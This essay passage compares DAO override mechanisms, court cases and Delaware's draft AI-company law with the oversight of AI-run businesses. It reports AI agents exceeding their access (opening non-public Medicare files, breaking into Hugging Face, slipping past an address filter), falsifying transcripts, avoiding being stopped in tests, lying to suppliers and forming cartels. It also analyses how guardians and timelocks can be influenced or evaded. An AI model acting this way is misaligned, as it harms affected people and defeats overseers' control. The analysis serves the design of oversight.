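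Buterin and Princeton CITP's analysis differ on how urgent the Bitcoin case was. Buterin thought that Bitcoin would have carried on if the developers had done nothing, with some inconvenience for users of the old version. The CITP analysis argues that the split would have lasted for days, because many miners leave their machines unattended, and that thieves would have had time to spend the same coins on both sides of the split. The second view is more convincing, because a user did spend coins twice within a few hours, and every miner who followed the warning to upgrade made the switch back harder.

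DAO code meets the last condition because a smart contract has no aims for an override to frustrate, and it cannot detect a vote to freeze its funds and move them before the freeze. The thief could have tried to move the funds, but The DAO kept applying the same rules until its balance changed. Its developers may have left nobody with the power to change the code, which makes an override harder, but the code does not add new obstacles in response to attempts to override it.

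The soft fork failed because of a fixed obstacle in Ethereum's design, not because an opponent adapted to it. Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) argues that the flaw in the freeze is a general property of Ethereum. Even a majority of miners cannot block transactions based on what a program does when it runs without exposing themselves to the same attack. Researchers found the flaw by reading the published plan before anyone had lost money. The hard fork avoided it, but an adaptive opponent could have responded to the hard fork too.

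### Overriding AI agents

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after it happened. The company presumably could have stopped its agent in June, but it did not yet know what the agent was doing. By August the disclosure was complete. Ethereum's users could move stolen ether to another account, but a disclosure cannot be undone. Deleting any copies and removing the agent's access would only limit further disclosure and use of the information.

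Outsiders also noticed first when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI traced it to its own systems. The public cannot watch an agent the way it can watch a DAO's proposals, because the agent's activity usually appears only in the logs of its operator and of those it affects.

Lacking the power to act is much less of a problem for an AI company than for a DAO, as OpenAI's decisions over the following weeks showed. On August 7 it paused internal work on its GPT-6 Astra model that did not meet stricter controls. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards) for models it was preparing to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

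Those measures did not prevent another failure. On September 20 an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. By September 25 it had said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all other work in which those models used tools. OpenAI's report attributed the pause to the September 20 episode, whereas the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. The company said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

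On September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. This override came at the best time, before any customer was using the model. Withdrawing it after release would have disrupted every business that relied on it and could not have undone its agents' earlier actions.

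OpenAI did not need a poll or miners to make these decisions, so it could stop more in a day than Ethereum's users could in a month. But it also decides when to resume, and waiting costs it revenue and gives competitors time to catch up. BTC Guild faced a similar conflict in 2013 and gave up its own rewards. Such cases show that people with the power to act sometimes do so at their own expense, but not that an operator will do so when it would lose more or when nobody outside knows about the problem.

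The DAO record helps least with the last condition. In tests, some AI models have acted to avoid being stopped. Stopping an agent once therefore gives an operator less assurance about the next attempt than testing a contract's pause function would. By then the agent may be running a newer model, or may have learned from its notes how the first stop worked.

Agents can work against an override even if they are not trying to keep running. The message board that OpenAI's agents used before the Hugging Face attack replaced one that engineers had wiped a few days earlier. The agents were not necessarily defying the engineers, because an agent stuck on an impossible task has a reason to look for help whether or not someone has just removed its previous source of help. A partial stop can fail in the same way at a company. If an owner blocks an AI manager's account with one supplier but leaves its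 purchasing target in place, the manager may order the same goods from another supplier.

An owner can reduce this risk by keeping the means of stopping the manager out of the manager's reach. For example, the owner can have the bank refuse payments instead of relying on the manager to stop making them. Rehearsals also help. After the 2013 split, Bitcoin's developers prepared 52 test alerts, one to send each week on a test network, and checked that people in different time zones held the keys for sending real ones. An AI-run company could similarly practice blocking payments by its manager, though a manager that recognized the rehearsal might behave better than it would in an emergency.

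### How much a delay helps

A timelock keeps harm pending while people look for mistakes. Its value depends on how quickly they find them. Suppose people take five days on average to notice a bad decision, and the chance of noticing it is the same each day however long it has already escaped attention. Detection times then follow an exponential distribution, and the share of bad decisions that people notice before execution is:

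share caught = 1 − e^(−length of timelock ÷ average detection time)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. With a seven-day timelock, the share is 1 − e^(−7/5), or 75 percent.

| Timelock | Detection averages 5 days | Detection averages 5 days, and stopping the decision takes 1 more | Detection averages 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 33% | 18% | 86% |
| 7 days | 75% | 70% | 99.9% |
| 28 days | 99.6% | 99.5% | Almost 100% |

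Only the ratio of detection time to timelock length matters, so halving the detection time helps as much as doubling the timelock, without delaying good decisions. A slow response also weakens short timelocks the most. A two-day timelock loses almost half its value if people need one day to gather signatures.

These figures are only illustrative, and they are probably optimistic for long delays because they are based on the assumption that somebody eventually notices every bad decision. If a tenth of bad decisions are so well disguised or poorly watched that nobody ever notices them, no timelock will catch more than 90 percent. Synthetify's attacker passed a harmful proposal after seven days in which nobody else voted, and another three weeks might have made no difference. OpenAI learned of the Medicare access at least 44 days after it happened. If detection averaged five days, a wait that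 long would occur about once in 6,600 cases, so a five-day average does not fit agents that nobody is watching closely.

Delay also causes problems for an organization that makes many decisions. The shop manager described earlier makes 4,000 a day, so a seven-day timelock on all of them would leave 28,000 waiting at any time. Customers would wait a week for a $5 refund, and the manager would set prices using week-old stock figures. Many decisions also depend on earlier ones. The manager cannot sensibly choose Tuesday's order before knowing whether Monday's will go ahead.

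The shop can avoid most of this by delaying only what it cannot undo. It can correct a wrong price the next morning and usually recover a mistaken refund through the customer's next bill. It cannot easily recover a transfer to a new foreign account, restore records after deleting the last copy, or withdraw from a signed lease. If 20 of the 4,000 daily decisions are this hard to undo, a seven-day delay leaves 140 waiting. At three minutes each, a supervisor can check the day's 20 in an hour.

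Any rule that sorts decisions into the two groups will have gaps. If the shop delays transfers above $1,000, a manager could send $20,000 as 20 payments of $1,000. The rule should also limit the total that can leave without delay, both per day and per recipient. Delay is impractical for some irreversible actions. An agent that needs a customer's file to answer a question cannot wait a week, so the shop has to decide in advance which files the agent may open.

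Software can check some actions without a waiting period. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, describe a system that Linea, another network built on Ethereum, adopted in January 2026. Developers list outcomes that should never occur, such as a healthy loan account falling into forced sale within one transaction. The network simulates every transaction and drops any that would produce a listed outcome. A check of this kind might have stopped Beanstalk's attacker, who acted too fast for people to respond. But it stops only the outcomes that developers thought to list, so an AI-run shop could use one to reject a second payment of the same invoice, but not to judge whether a new supplier is honest.

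### Power to rescue without power to seize

Every override depends on somebody to use it, and that person may be dishonest, mistaken or deceived. One answer is to limit the person's powers, as with the curators Buterin discussed in 2016, who could rescue a fund but not seize it. In his example, they could use a switch to block a certain kind of action for 48 hours.

In an AI-run company, a guardian might be able to freeze outgoing payments for 48 hours but not to send money, change the manager's instructions or choose a new bank. A corrupt guardian could delay the payroll by two days but could not steal it. The design also needs to limit how often the guardian can renew the freeze. Otherwise the guardian could demand money in exchange for lifting it, much as the defenders of Indexed Finance gained leverage by threatening to lock up its assets.

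In the larger blockchain cases, the power to freeze stolen money would not have been enough to return it. The thieves held the keys, so the money had to be taken from their accounts. Sui's validators separated freezing the money from moving it. Validators with a little over a third of the stake could freeze it quickly, but moving it took a vote and a software change that worked for only two transactions. Arbitrum separated the steps less strictly, because its council took the ether out of the attacker's address before members voted on where it should go. A member who supported the freeze wrote in the forum thread *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) that no published criteria determined when the council could do this again. The member asked for a policy stating what justifies bypassing a vote, who may request it and what the council must disclose afterward.

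Rescuers with good intentions can also overstep. After the Ethereum fork, the friendly hackers still controlled coins on Ethereum Classic that they had taken to protect The DAO's investors. In August 2016 they sent 2.9 million of these coins to an exchange and tried to sell them for ether. The exchange froze most of the coins and later returned them, and the group set up a contract for refunds. The hackers may have thought investors would prefer ether, but they could not have made that choice if their power had been limited to rescue.

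Elem and Talmon regard the power to intervene as another target for attack and abuse. They cite a scan of 166 blockchains in which 16 already had functions for freezing funds and another 19 could add them with minor changes. Some of the overrides they list had nothing to do with recovering stolen money. For example, the issuer of a token called WLFI blacklisted $107 million belonging to Justin Sun, the investor in the Steemit dispute. Whether or not that was justified, it shows that a power people accept as a defense against thieves can also be used against an investor who has fallen out with the issuer.

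Bitcoin Magazine raised the same concern in 2013. It asked whether a few pool operators who could reverse six hours of Bitcoin's ledger could also block payments from an illegal market or raise the limit on the total number of bitcoins. It answered that individual miners can leave a pool within moments, and had done so in 2011 when a pool called Deepbit passed half of the network's computing power. The ability to withdraw borrowed power is a real check on the people who hold it, but it protects fewer people in an AI-run company. An owner can replace a guardian, while employees and customers can usually only leave the company.

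This objection is a reason to keep override powers small, but not to abolish them. DAOs without any such power, such as Build Finance, lost their assets to outsiders who faced no limits. Elem and Talmon's data on 705 incidents also suggest that small powers can be effective. Interventions aimed at particular accounts or features contained losses about as often as those that stopped a whole protocol or network, and were slightly faster at the median. This may be partly because the targeted interventions were used in easier cases, since a team can freeze a single account only if it knows which one to freeze. Still, the result gives an owner reason to try blocking one suspicious payee before closing the company's bank account.

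An AI manager can also try to influence the guardian. It writes reports that the guardian may rely on, and it could describe a necessary freeze as a costly mistake. An outsider could forge a warning to make the guardian freeze a legitimate payment. A second AI agent would respond faster as guardian, but Claudius and Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model, both accepted the same forged minutes. A guardian should therefore be able to check the bank's records directly, and an AI guardian should run on a different model from the manager's.

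Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. Elem and Talmon point to Israel, which has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency since 1948, partly because other laws depend on it. A company could make a guardian's powers expire each year unless its owners renew them, but the owners would have to review how the guardian had used those powers, or renewal would become routine there too.

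## Responsibility and legitimacy: evidence from courts and legislatures

People harmed by a DAO can struggle to find someone to sue, because many DAOs have no legal entity and their members use pseudonyms. Benedict (2025), in *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?*, argues that regulators usually assume they can identify decision-makers, hold them to account, and enforce the law within a defined jurisdiction. Benedict expects autonomous AI-run organizations to undermine all three assumptions, since an anonymous founder could launch one on servers in several countries, and it would have no chief executive to question. Courts have already dealt with DAOs that had some of these features.

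### Ooki DAO and the people who voted

Ooki DAO controlled software that let people trade cryptocurrencies with borrowed money. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such trading in the United States, settled a case against the founders and their company, bZeroX, which had run the software before the DAO did. The agency also sued the DAO at the same time for the same conduct, which included offering trades outside a registered exchange and ignoring rules against money laundering.

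To sue Ooki DAO, the CFTC had to treat it as more than a program, so it called the DAO an unincorporated association, meaning a voluntary group that people form without a charter to pursue a common objective. Ifrah Law's *CFTC wins suit against DAO with potential broad implications for DAO ecosystem* quotes the CFTC's reasoning that anyone who votes tokens to affect a decision has voluntarily joined the group that governs the software. The CFTC's definition excluded people who bought tokens but never voted.

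This test ignores how many tokens someone holds. In the hypothetical DAO with one million tokens, someone who holds ten and votes once would be a member, while someone who holds 300,000 and never votes would not. The test also gives cautious holders a reason not to vote, and low turnout makes it cheaper for an attacker to win a vote.

The DAO had no office that could receive court papers, so the CFTC sent them through the DAO's online help chat and posted them in its forum. Lawyers for crypto groups objected that this method was aimed at anyone who had ever used the platform. According to The Block's *CFTC and crypto lawyers duke it out over service* (2022), Judge William Orrick answered that the CFTC seemed to be suing "an entity, not a technology". Even so, Orrick (2022) ordered the CFTC to try to serve the two founders as token holders, so that at least one identifiable person would have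 notice. On December 20, he ruled that the CFTC did not have to serve the other holders individually, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Court Rules Digital Asset DAOs Can Be Sued by the CFTC* (2023) explains.

Nobody appeared in court for the DAO, so Orrick entered a default judgment against it on June 8, 2023. According to CFTC (2023), he found that the DAO was a "person" under the commodities law, imposed a penalty of $643,542, and ordered the DAO and its web hosts to take down its website. In a separate settlement, the CFTC had already found the founders liable, as members, for any debts arising from the DAO's violations.

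The judgment is a weak precedent because the DAO offered no defense, although four outside groups filed briefs. A likely reason no one defended it, according to a lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, is that anyone who did would have established that they were a member and might have become personally liable. The court's power over the software was also limited. A web host must obey a court order, but contracts on a blockchain keep working without a website.

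### Lido DAO and the investors within reach

Lido DAO runs a service that helps people earn rewards for supporting the Ethereum network. An investor named Samuels bought its tokens on an exchange, sold them at a loss, and sued, claiming that Lido should have registered them as securities. According to the court's order in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (N.D. Cal.), his complaint described three founders who were in remote or unknown locations. But he also sued four investment firms with known addresses that had bought tokens from the DAO.

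Judge Vince Chhabria ruled on November 18, 2024, that Samuels had adequately alleged a general partnership. In California, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners can form a partnership without signing anything or intending to. Each partner can be liable for all the partnership's debts, so a claimant who won $10 million against the partnership could collect everything from one wealthy partner, who would then have to pursue the others for their shares.

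Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) reports that the Lido DAO ruling relied chiefly on the argument that the firms had "meaningfully participated" in governance. The Defiant's *California rules governance participants are liable for Lido DAO's actions* overstates the result by reporting that all four firms were found to have acted as partners. At that stage, Judge Chhabria had to decide only whether the allegations, if true, would be enough to hold the firms liable, and he dismissed the claims against one of them, Robot Ventures.

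The Lido case concerned large investors accused of helping to run a business. Critics in the crypto industry went further than those facts when they warned that even posting in a forum might now make someone liable. But the ruling left the boundary unclear, and small holders who vote now and then cannot tell whether they could be liable. Patton Sullivan Brodehl's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles* notes that another federal court in California had already allowed a similar claim against bZx DAO in 2023.

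Both judges paid more attention to what people had done than to the word "autonomous". But they could not always reach the people who had done the most, and the Lido case continued against those Samuels could find. An AI-run shop with no legal entity would probably be easier for a court to deal with. The investor who takes its profits and the contractor who writes its instructions might well be partners if they run it together. The AI model's developer probably would not be a partner if it sells the same service to thousands of businesses for a fee and has no share in any of them.

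### Wyoming's answer

A 2021 Wyoming law lets a DAO settle its members' liability in advance by registering as a limited liability company, whose owners normally risk only what they invest. In return, the DAO must identify itself as a DAO in its name, keep an agent in the state to receive legal papers, and publish an identifier for the smart contracts that manage it. The original version of the law also required a DAO managed by code to use contracts that somebody could update, and it dissolved any DAO that approved no proposals and took no action for a year. In 2024 Wyoming added a legal form for nonprofit associations with at least 100 members.

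These rules address some earlier failures, such as the theft from the inactive Synthetify and the lack of any way to repair The DAO's code in time. But hidden operators can misuse the power to update code, so requiring that power is safer if members know who holds it. The law also helps only with DAOs that register. Founders who want to stay beyond the reach of courts, as the CFTC accused Ooki's founders of wanting, have no reason to register, because registering would give a court an address for the DAO.

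### Delaware's draft for companies managed by AI

Delaware, the legal home of more than two million companies, is considering a similar bargain for AI agents. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated June 2, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer, was the bill's main drafter. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) reported on November 30 that the bill was awaiting the legislature's return in January 2027.

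An AIC would have an AI agent as its manager and exactly one member, who is roughly its owner. The manager would run the business and keep a signed record of every action. An AIC could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and pursue any lawful purpose except banking. During the trial, it could deal only with organizations, not consumers.

The member would have to put in enough cash at the start and add more when necessary. Besides being able to pay its debts on time and having enough capital for its line of business, the AIC would have to meet two numerical conditions:

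total assets > total liabilities + minimum capital

cash and similar assets ≥ minimum capital

Delaware's Secretary of State would set the minimum. Suppose it is $100,000. An AIC that manages records for other companies has $300,000 in cash and $50,000 in debts, so it meets both conditions. Its manager then deletes a client's only copy of some files, and a court awards the client $2 million. If the member owes nothing more, the AIC's creditors share $300,000, or about 15 cents for each dollar owed.

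Whether the member would owe more is unclear. One provision makes the AIC's debts its own and protects the member from having to pay them "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely for being the member. Another requires the member to keep the AIC adequately capitalized and lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, the second provision would make the member add more than $1.85 million after the award, leaving little of the limited liability. A court might instead apply the duty only to ordinary shortfalls. Legislators could settle this question in a sentence, and the answer matters more to a victim than most of the other safeguards.

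Under the draft's clearer exceptions, the member is liable for using the AIC to commit fraud or a willful violation of law, and for letting it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. "Willful" here also covers people who should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. The member remains responsible under other laws for his or her own conduct, so a client might still sue over the member's careless choice of model or instructions.

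These exceptions work best against an owner who misuses the company, so the owner is best protected when the AI manager starts the misconduct by itself. If the manager forms a price cartel without being told to, as some did in simulations, the owner has not obviously "used" the company to break the law. A court would presume that the manager knew whatever it could work out from its training and intended the foreseeable results of its actions, but that helps to make only the AIC liable, not its owner.

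### Time limits and state powers

Reports differ on the length of the sandbox, a supervised trial in which selected companies can operate under special rules, because the draft act contains several periods. The sandbox would last 30 months from the date the state puts the law into effect, which is at most six months after enactment. Each company would have 24 months from registration to complete its test, and the act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extend it. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* describes the 30 months as the application period, but a committee would set the deadline for applications.

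| Months after enactment | If the sandbox opens at once | If it opens as late as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox opens | 0 | 6 |
| Last month to register and still have 24 months | 6 | 12 |
| Sandbox ends | 30 | 36 |
| Act expires | 36 | 36 |
| Final report due, if a test runs to the end | 36 | 42 |

If the sandbox opens late, the committee's final report might not be due until six months after the act expires, and legislators would have to decide whether to extend the law before seeing the report. The manager's records might also be gone by the time someone sues in the third year after a dissolved AIC publishes a notice. Some claims can begin up to three years after that notice, but a company must keep its records for at least two years after leaving the sandbox.

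The Secretary of State, or an appointee, could suspend a company immediately and order its dissolution for breaking the law, going beyond its approved purpose, or harming the state's interests. Creditors and the Attorney General could also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve it. Applicants would have to swear that they can shut their agent down. These rules provide the power to act, but a successful override also depends on other conditions.

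### Supporters and critics

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, present the company form as a way to make AI agents accountable. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, a firm that applies AI to legal work. They argue that agents will do business whether or not states approve, and that a legal identity gives an injured party an identifiable entity to sue that has money to pay. They expect the activity to move offshore or onto anonymous networks if America offers no supervised option. Gandorfer and Micheler partly support their view of legal personality, which lets courts hold an organization itself liable as well as protecting its owners.

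Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that the state would be irresponsible to ignore the idea of AI-run companies, given how many companies form there. This is a reason to study the idea, but not a reason to adopt any particular liability rule.

David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about outsourcing liability. Andon Labs has already put AI managers in charge of a shop and a café without using a special kind of company. An ordinary LLC could protect the owner of such a business too, and it would have no duty to publish warnings or log every action. An AIC would also give a member who keeps it well funded a defense against the claim that the AI manager was simply the member's agent or instrument. Owners would accept more supervision in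 exchange for that certainty.

Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, doubts that the exchange is fair. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* quotes him as expecting an overly generous liability shield without a well-developed justification. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia told WHYY that the proposal has no overall plan for dealing with the harm AI-run companies might cause and reveals little about which companies officials would admit. State legislator Frank Burns thinks the protection would encourage riskier models, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026).

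The record-keeping company shows why Burns may be right. If its member can lose only the $300,000 in the company, the member has no financial reason to spend $400,000 on a safer system, even if that system would certainly prevent a $2 million loss. A higher capital minimum would help, as would compulsory insurance, because an insurer could charge more for a manager with a poor record.

On October 26, Representative James Comer, the Republican chair of the House oversight committee, asked Delaware to provide its documents on the proposal by November 9. He feared that the proposal would protect powerful AI companies from responsibility for reckless acts. He also raised the possibility of regulatory capture, in which hidden interests use the rules to shut out competitors, as WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* reports. Governor Matt Meyer dismissed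 the request's timing, days before an election, as political.

The people shaping the policy may have conflicts of interest. Nay's company leads the partnership developing the framework for businesses, and Delaware paid the company $10,000 for consulting in September. Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee that admits companies, and she has spoken of the revenue a new type of company could bring. Company taxes and fees already supply about a third of the state budget, according to Spotlight Delaware. The payment is small and none of this proves regulatory capture, but an official who wants the new form to succeed would also decide when to suspend the companies using it.

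State Representative Krista Griffith replied that the subcommittee had worked hard to protect residents. She mentioned a lawyer's review of the logs, and Fasken describes a requirement that the AI check each action against coded limits before proceeding. Neither safeguard is in the June draft, though later versions may be stricter. The subcommittee's chair, Patrick Callahan, argued that recent escapes by AI agents do not discredit a legal sandbox, because people do not scrap the fire code when a fire gets through a wall. The comparison is partly fair, but unlike a fire inspector, someone inspecting an AI manager would rely on records the AI wrote and could falsify, as OpenAI's agents did with their transcripts.

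### Liability after the harm and before it

Werbach argues in *Agents, Inc* that law cannot work properly on AI agents without ways to identify who is responsible, trace what caused a harm, attribute authority and ensure that money is available. The two routes provide these to different degrees.

| What a claimant needs | A DAO with no legal entity | An AIC under the June draft |
|---|---|---|
| A name | Often a pseudonym, so claimants pursue founders, voters or large investors | The member's name, on a public certificate |
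| A record | Votes and payments on a public ledger | The manager's own signed records, which the public cannot inspect |
| Someone responsible | Anyone a court later counts as a member or partner | The AIC, and its member if an exception applies |
| Money | Members' or partners' own assets, if a court can reach them | The AIC's capital, and possibly more from its member |

Unlimited liability can be worth less to a victim than limited liability. Someone who loses $2 million through a DAO and has a one-in-ten chance of collecting it all would recover $200,000 on average, less than the roughly $293,000 that the record-keeping company's client would receive under the narrower reading of the member's duty. With a one-in-four chance, the average would be $500,000. Unlimited liability still gives owners a stronger reason to take care, provided they think a court could find them.

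Delaware's approach restores two of Benedict's assumptions by naming a member and placing disputes in a Delaware court. It deliberately weakens the remaining one, accountability, by capping what the member can lose. The Ooki and Lido cases had the reverse problem. The judges were willing to assign responsibility, but some of the people concerned were missing or unknown. Neither Delaware's approach nor these rulings can reach an operator who registers nowhere and hides well.

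### Consent and "code is law"

A court can decide who pays without deciding whether an organization's power was legitimate. An organization's power is legitimate when people accept, for good reasons, that it is entitled to make the decisions it makes. These reasons are usually the consent of the people affected, the fairness of the procedure or the quality of the results.

Blockchain supporters often base their arguments on consent. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig popularized the phrase "code is law" in 1999 to describe how software controls what people can do. Some blockchain users turned it into the principle that whatever the agreed code produces is valid. The DAO's published terms came close to this by giving its code priority over any description of the fund. Many supporters of Ethereum Classic rejected the 2016 fork on the same principle.

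The argument for treating a DAO's code as final is a serious one. Public code applies to everyone alike, people can read it before they join, and no official can make an exception for a friend. Exceptions tend to favor victims with influence. Ethereum's users reversed the theft from The DAO but not the later thefts from Beanstalk and Build Finance, which also ran on Ethereum. A rule that people can set aside after seeing the result also gives less protection to anyone who relied on it.

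People who consent to a set of rules do not thereby consent to every outcome the rules allow. Suppose five friends open a bank account for holidays and let any one of them withdraw money, and one of them empties it to buy a car. The bank was right to pay, because the friends had authorized withdrawals, but the others had not agreed to give away their savings. Similarly, The DAO's investors accepted a rule that let them leave with their own share, but they did not agree to let anyone use it to take other people's.

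This reply needs a limit, or anyone who lost money could claim never to have agreed. Investors in a DAO can foresee that they might lose a vote or back a bad project, and their consent reasonably covers both, but not a payment that nobody would have accepted if someone had pointed it out beforehand. Likewise, an owner who tells an AI manager to make a profit has accepted the risk of poor sales but has not agreed to forged invoices.

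People outside an organization often have not consented to its limited liability. Under the Delaware draft, an AIC must tell its business partners about this limit before dealing with them, so they can ask for a deposit or decline the deal. A company whose computers the manager breaks into gets no such warning. Limited liability is harder to justify against that company than against a supplier who knew the terms, but the draft treats them alike.

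### Procedure, results and reasons

Reijers and colleagues (*Now the Code Runs Itself*, 2018) distinguish on-chain governance, in which a blockchain's own code makes and enforces decisions, from off-chain governance, which covers everything else, including public debate, developers' choices and the law. They compare on-chain governance to the legal theorist Hans Kelsen's idea of law as a self-contained system of rules, which his critic Carl Schmitt mocked as a machine that runs itself. They use The DAO to show that private interests can turn the rules of on-chain governance to their own advantage, and that the code cannot handle an emergency its programmers did not foresee.

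Off-chain decisions are therefore hard to avoid, but they need fair procedures. In the Ooki case, opponents of the CFTC could submit arguments and the judge published his reasons, even though the DAO did not appear in court. Delaware's draft offers less protection, because the public cannot see the files that companies submit to the sandbox committee and no one can appeal its decisions to admit or expel a company. The need for speed may justify suspending a company without a hearing, but the company should still be able to get a review a month later.

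Good results can make up for some faults in procedure, though it matters who benefits. A simulated vending manager made a profit but lied to its suppliers, who would not have counted that profit as a good result if they had known. Legitimacy based on results therefore also depends on records that outsiders can check.

Before joining a DAO, a skilled reader of code can work out what its contract will do in a particular case, and anyone else can hire one. The contract cannot explain why a rule exists or respond to an objection. An AI manager is less predictable, but it can do both. If it refuses a customer a refund, the customer can ask why, point out a mistake and perhaps get the money.

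However, the manager's explanation may not be the real reason for its decision, just as Claude Fable 5.2's descriptions of its own programs were sometimes false. A fluent explanation can even persuade a customer to drop a valid complaint. Delaware's presumption about intent partly avoids this problem, because a court can start from what the manager did and what it could have foreseen. But the company can usually challenge a presumption, and might offer the manager's own account as evidence.

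An owner can test such explanations. If the manager says it refused a refund because the machine delivered the drink, the owner can check the sensor's record. If it says it treats all customers alike, the owner can submit two requests that differ only in the customer's name. An AI manager that passes such tests, and whose decisions a person can reverse, gives customers something that public code does not. Without those checks, a DAO member who can read the contract is better off than a customer who can rely only on the manager's explanation.
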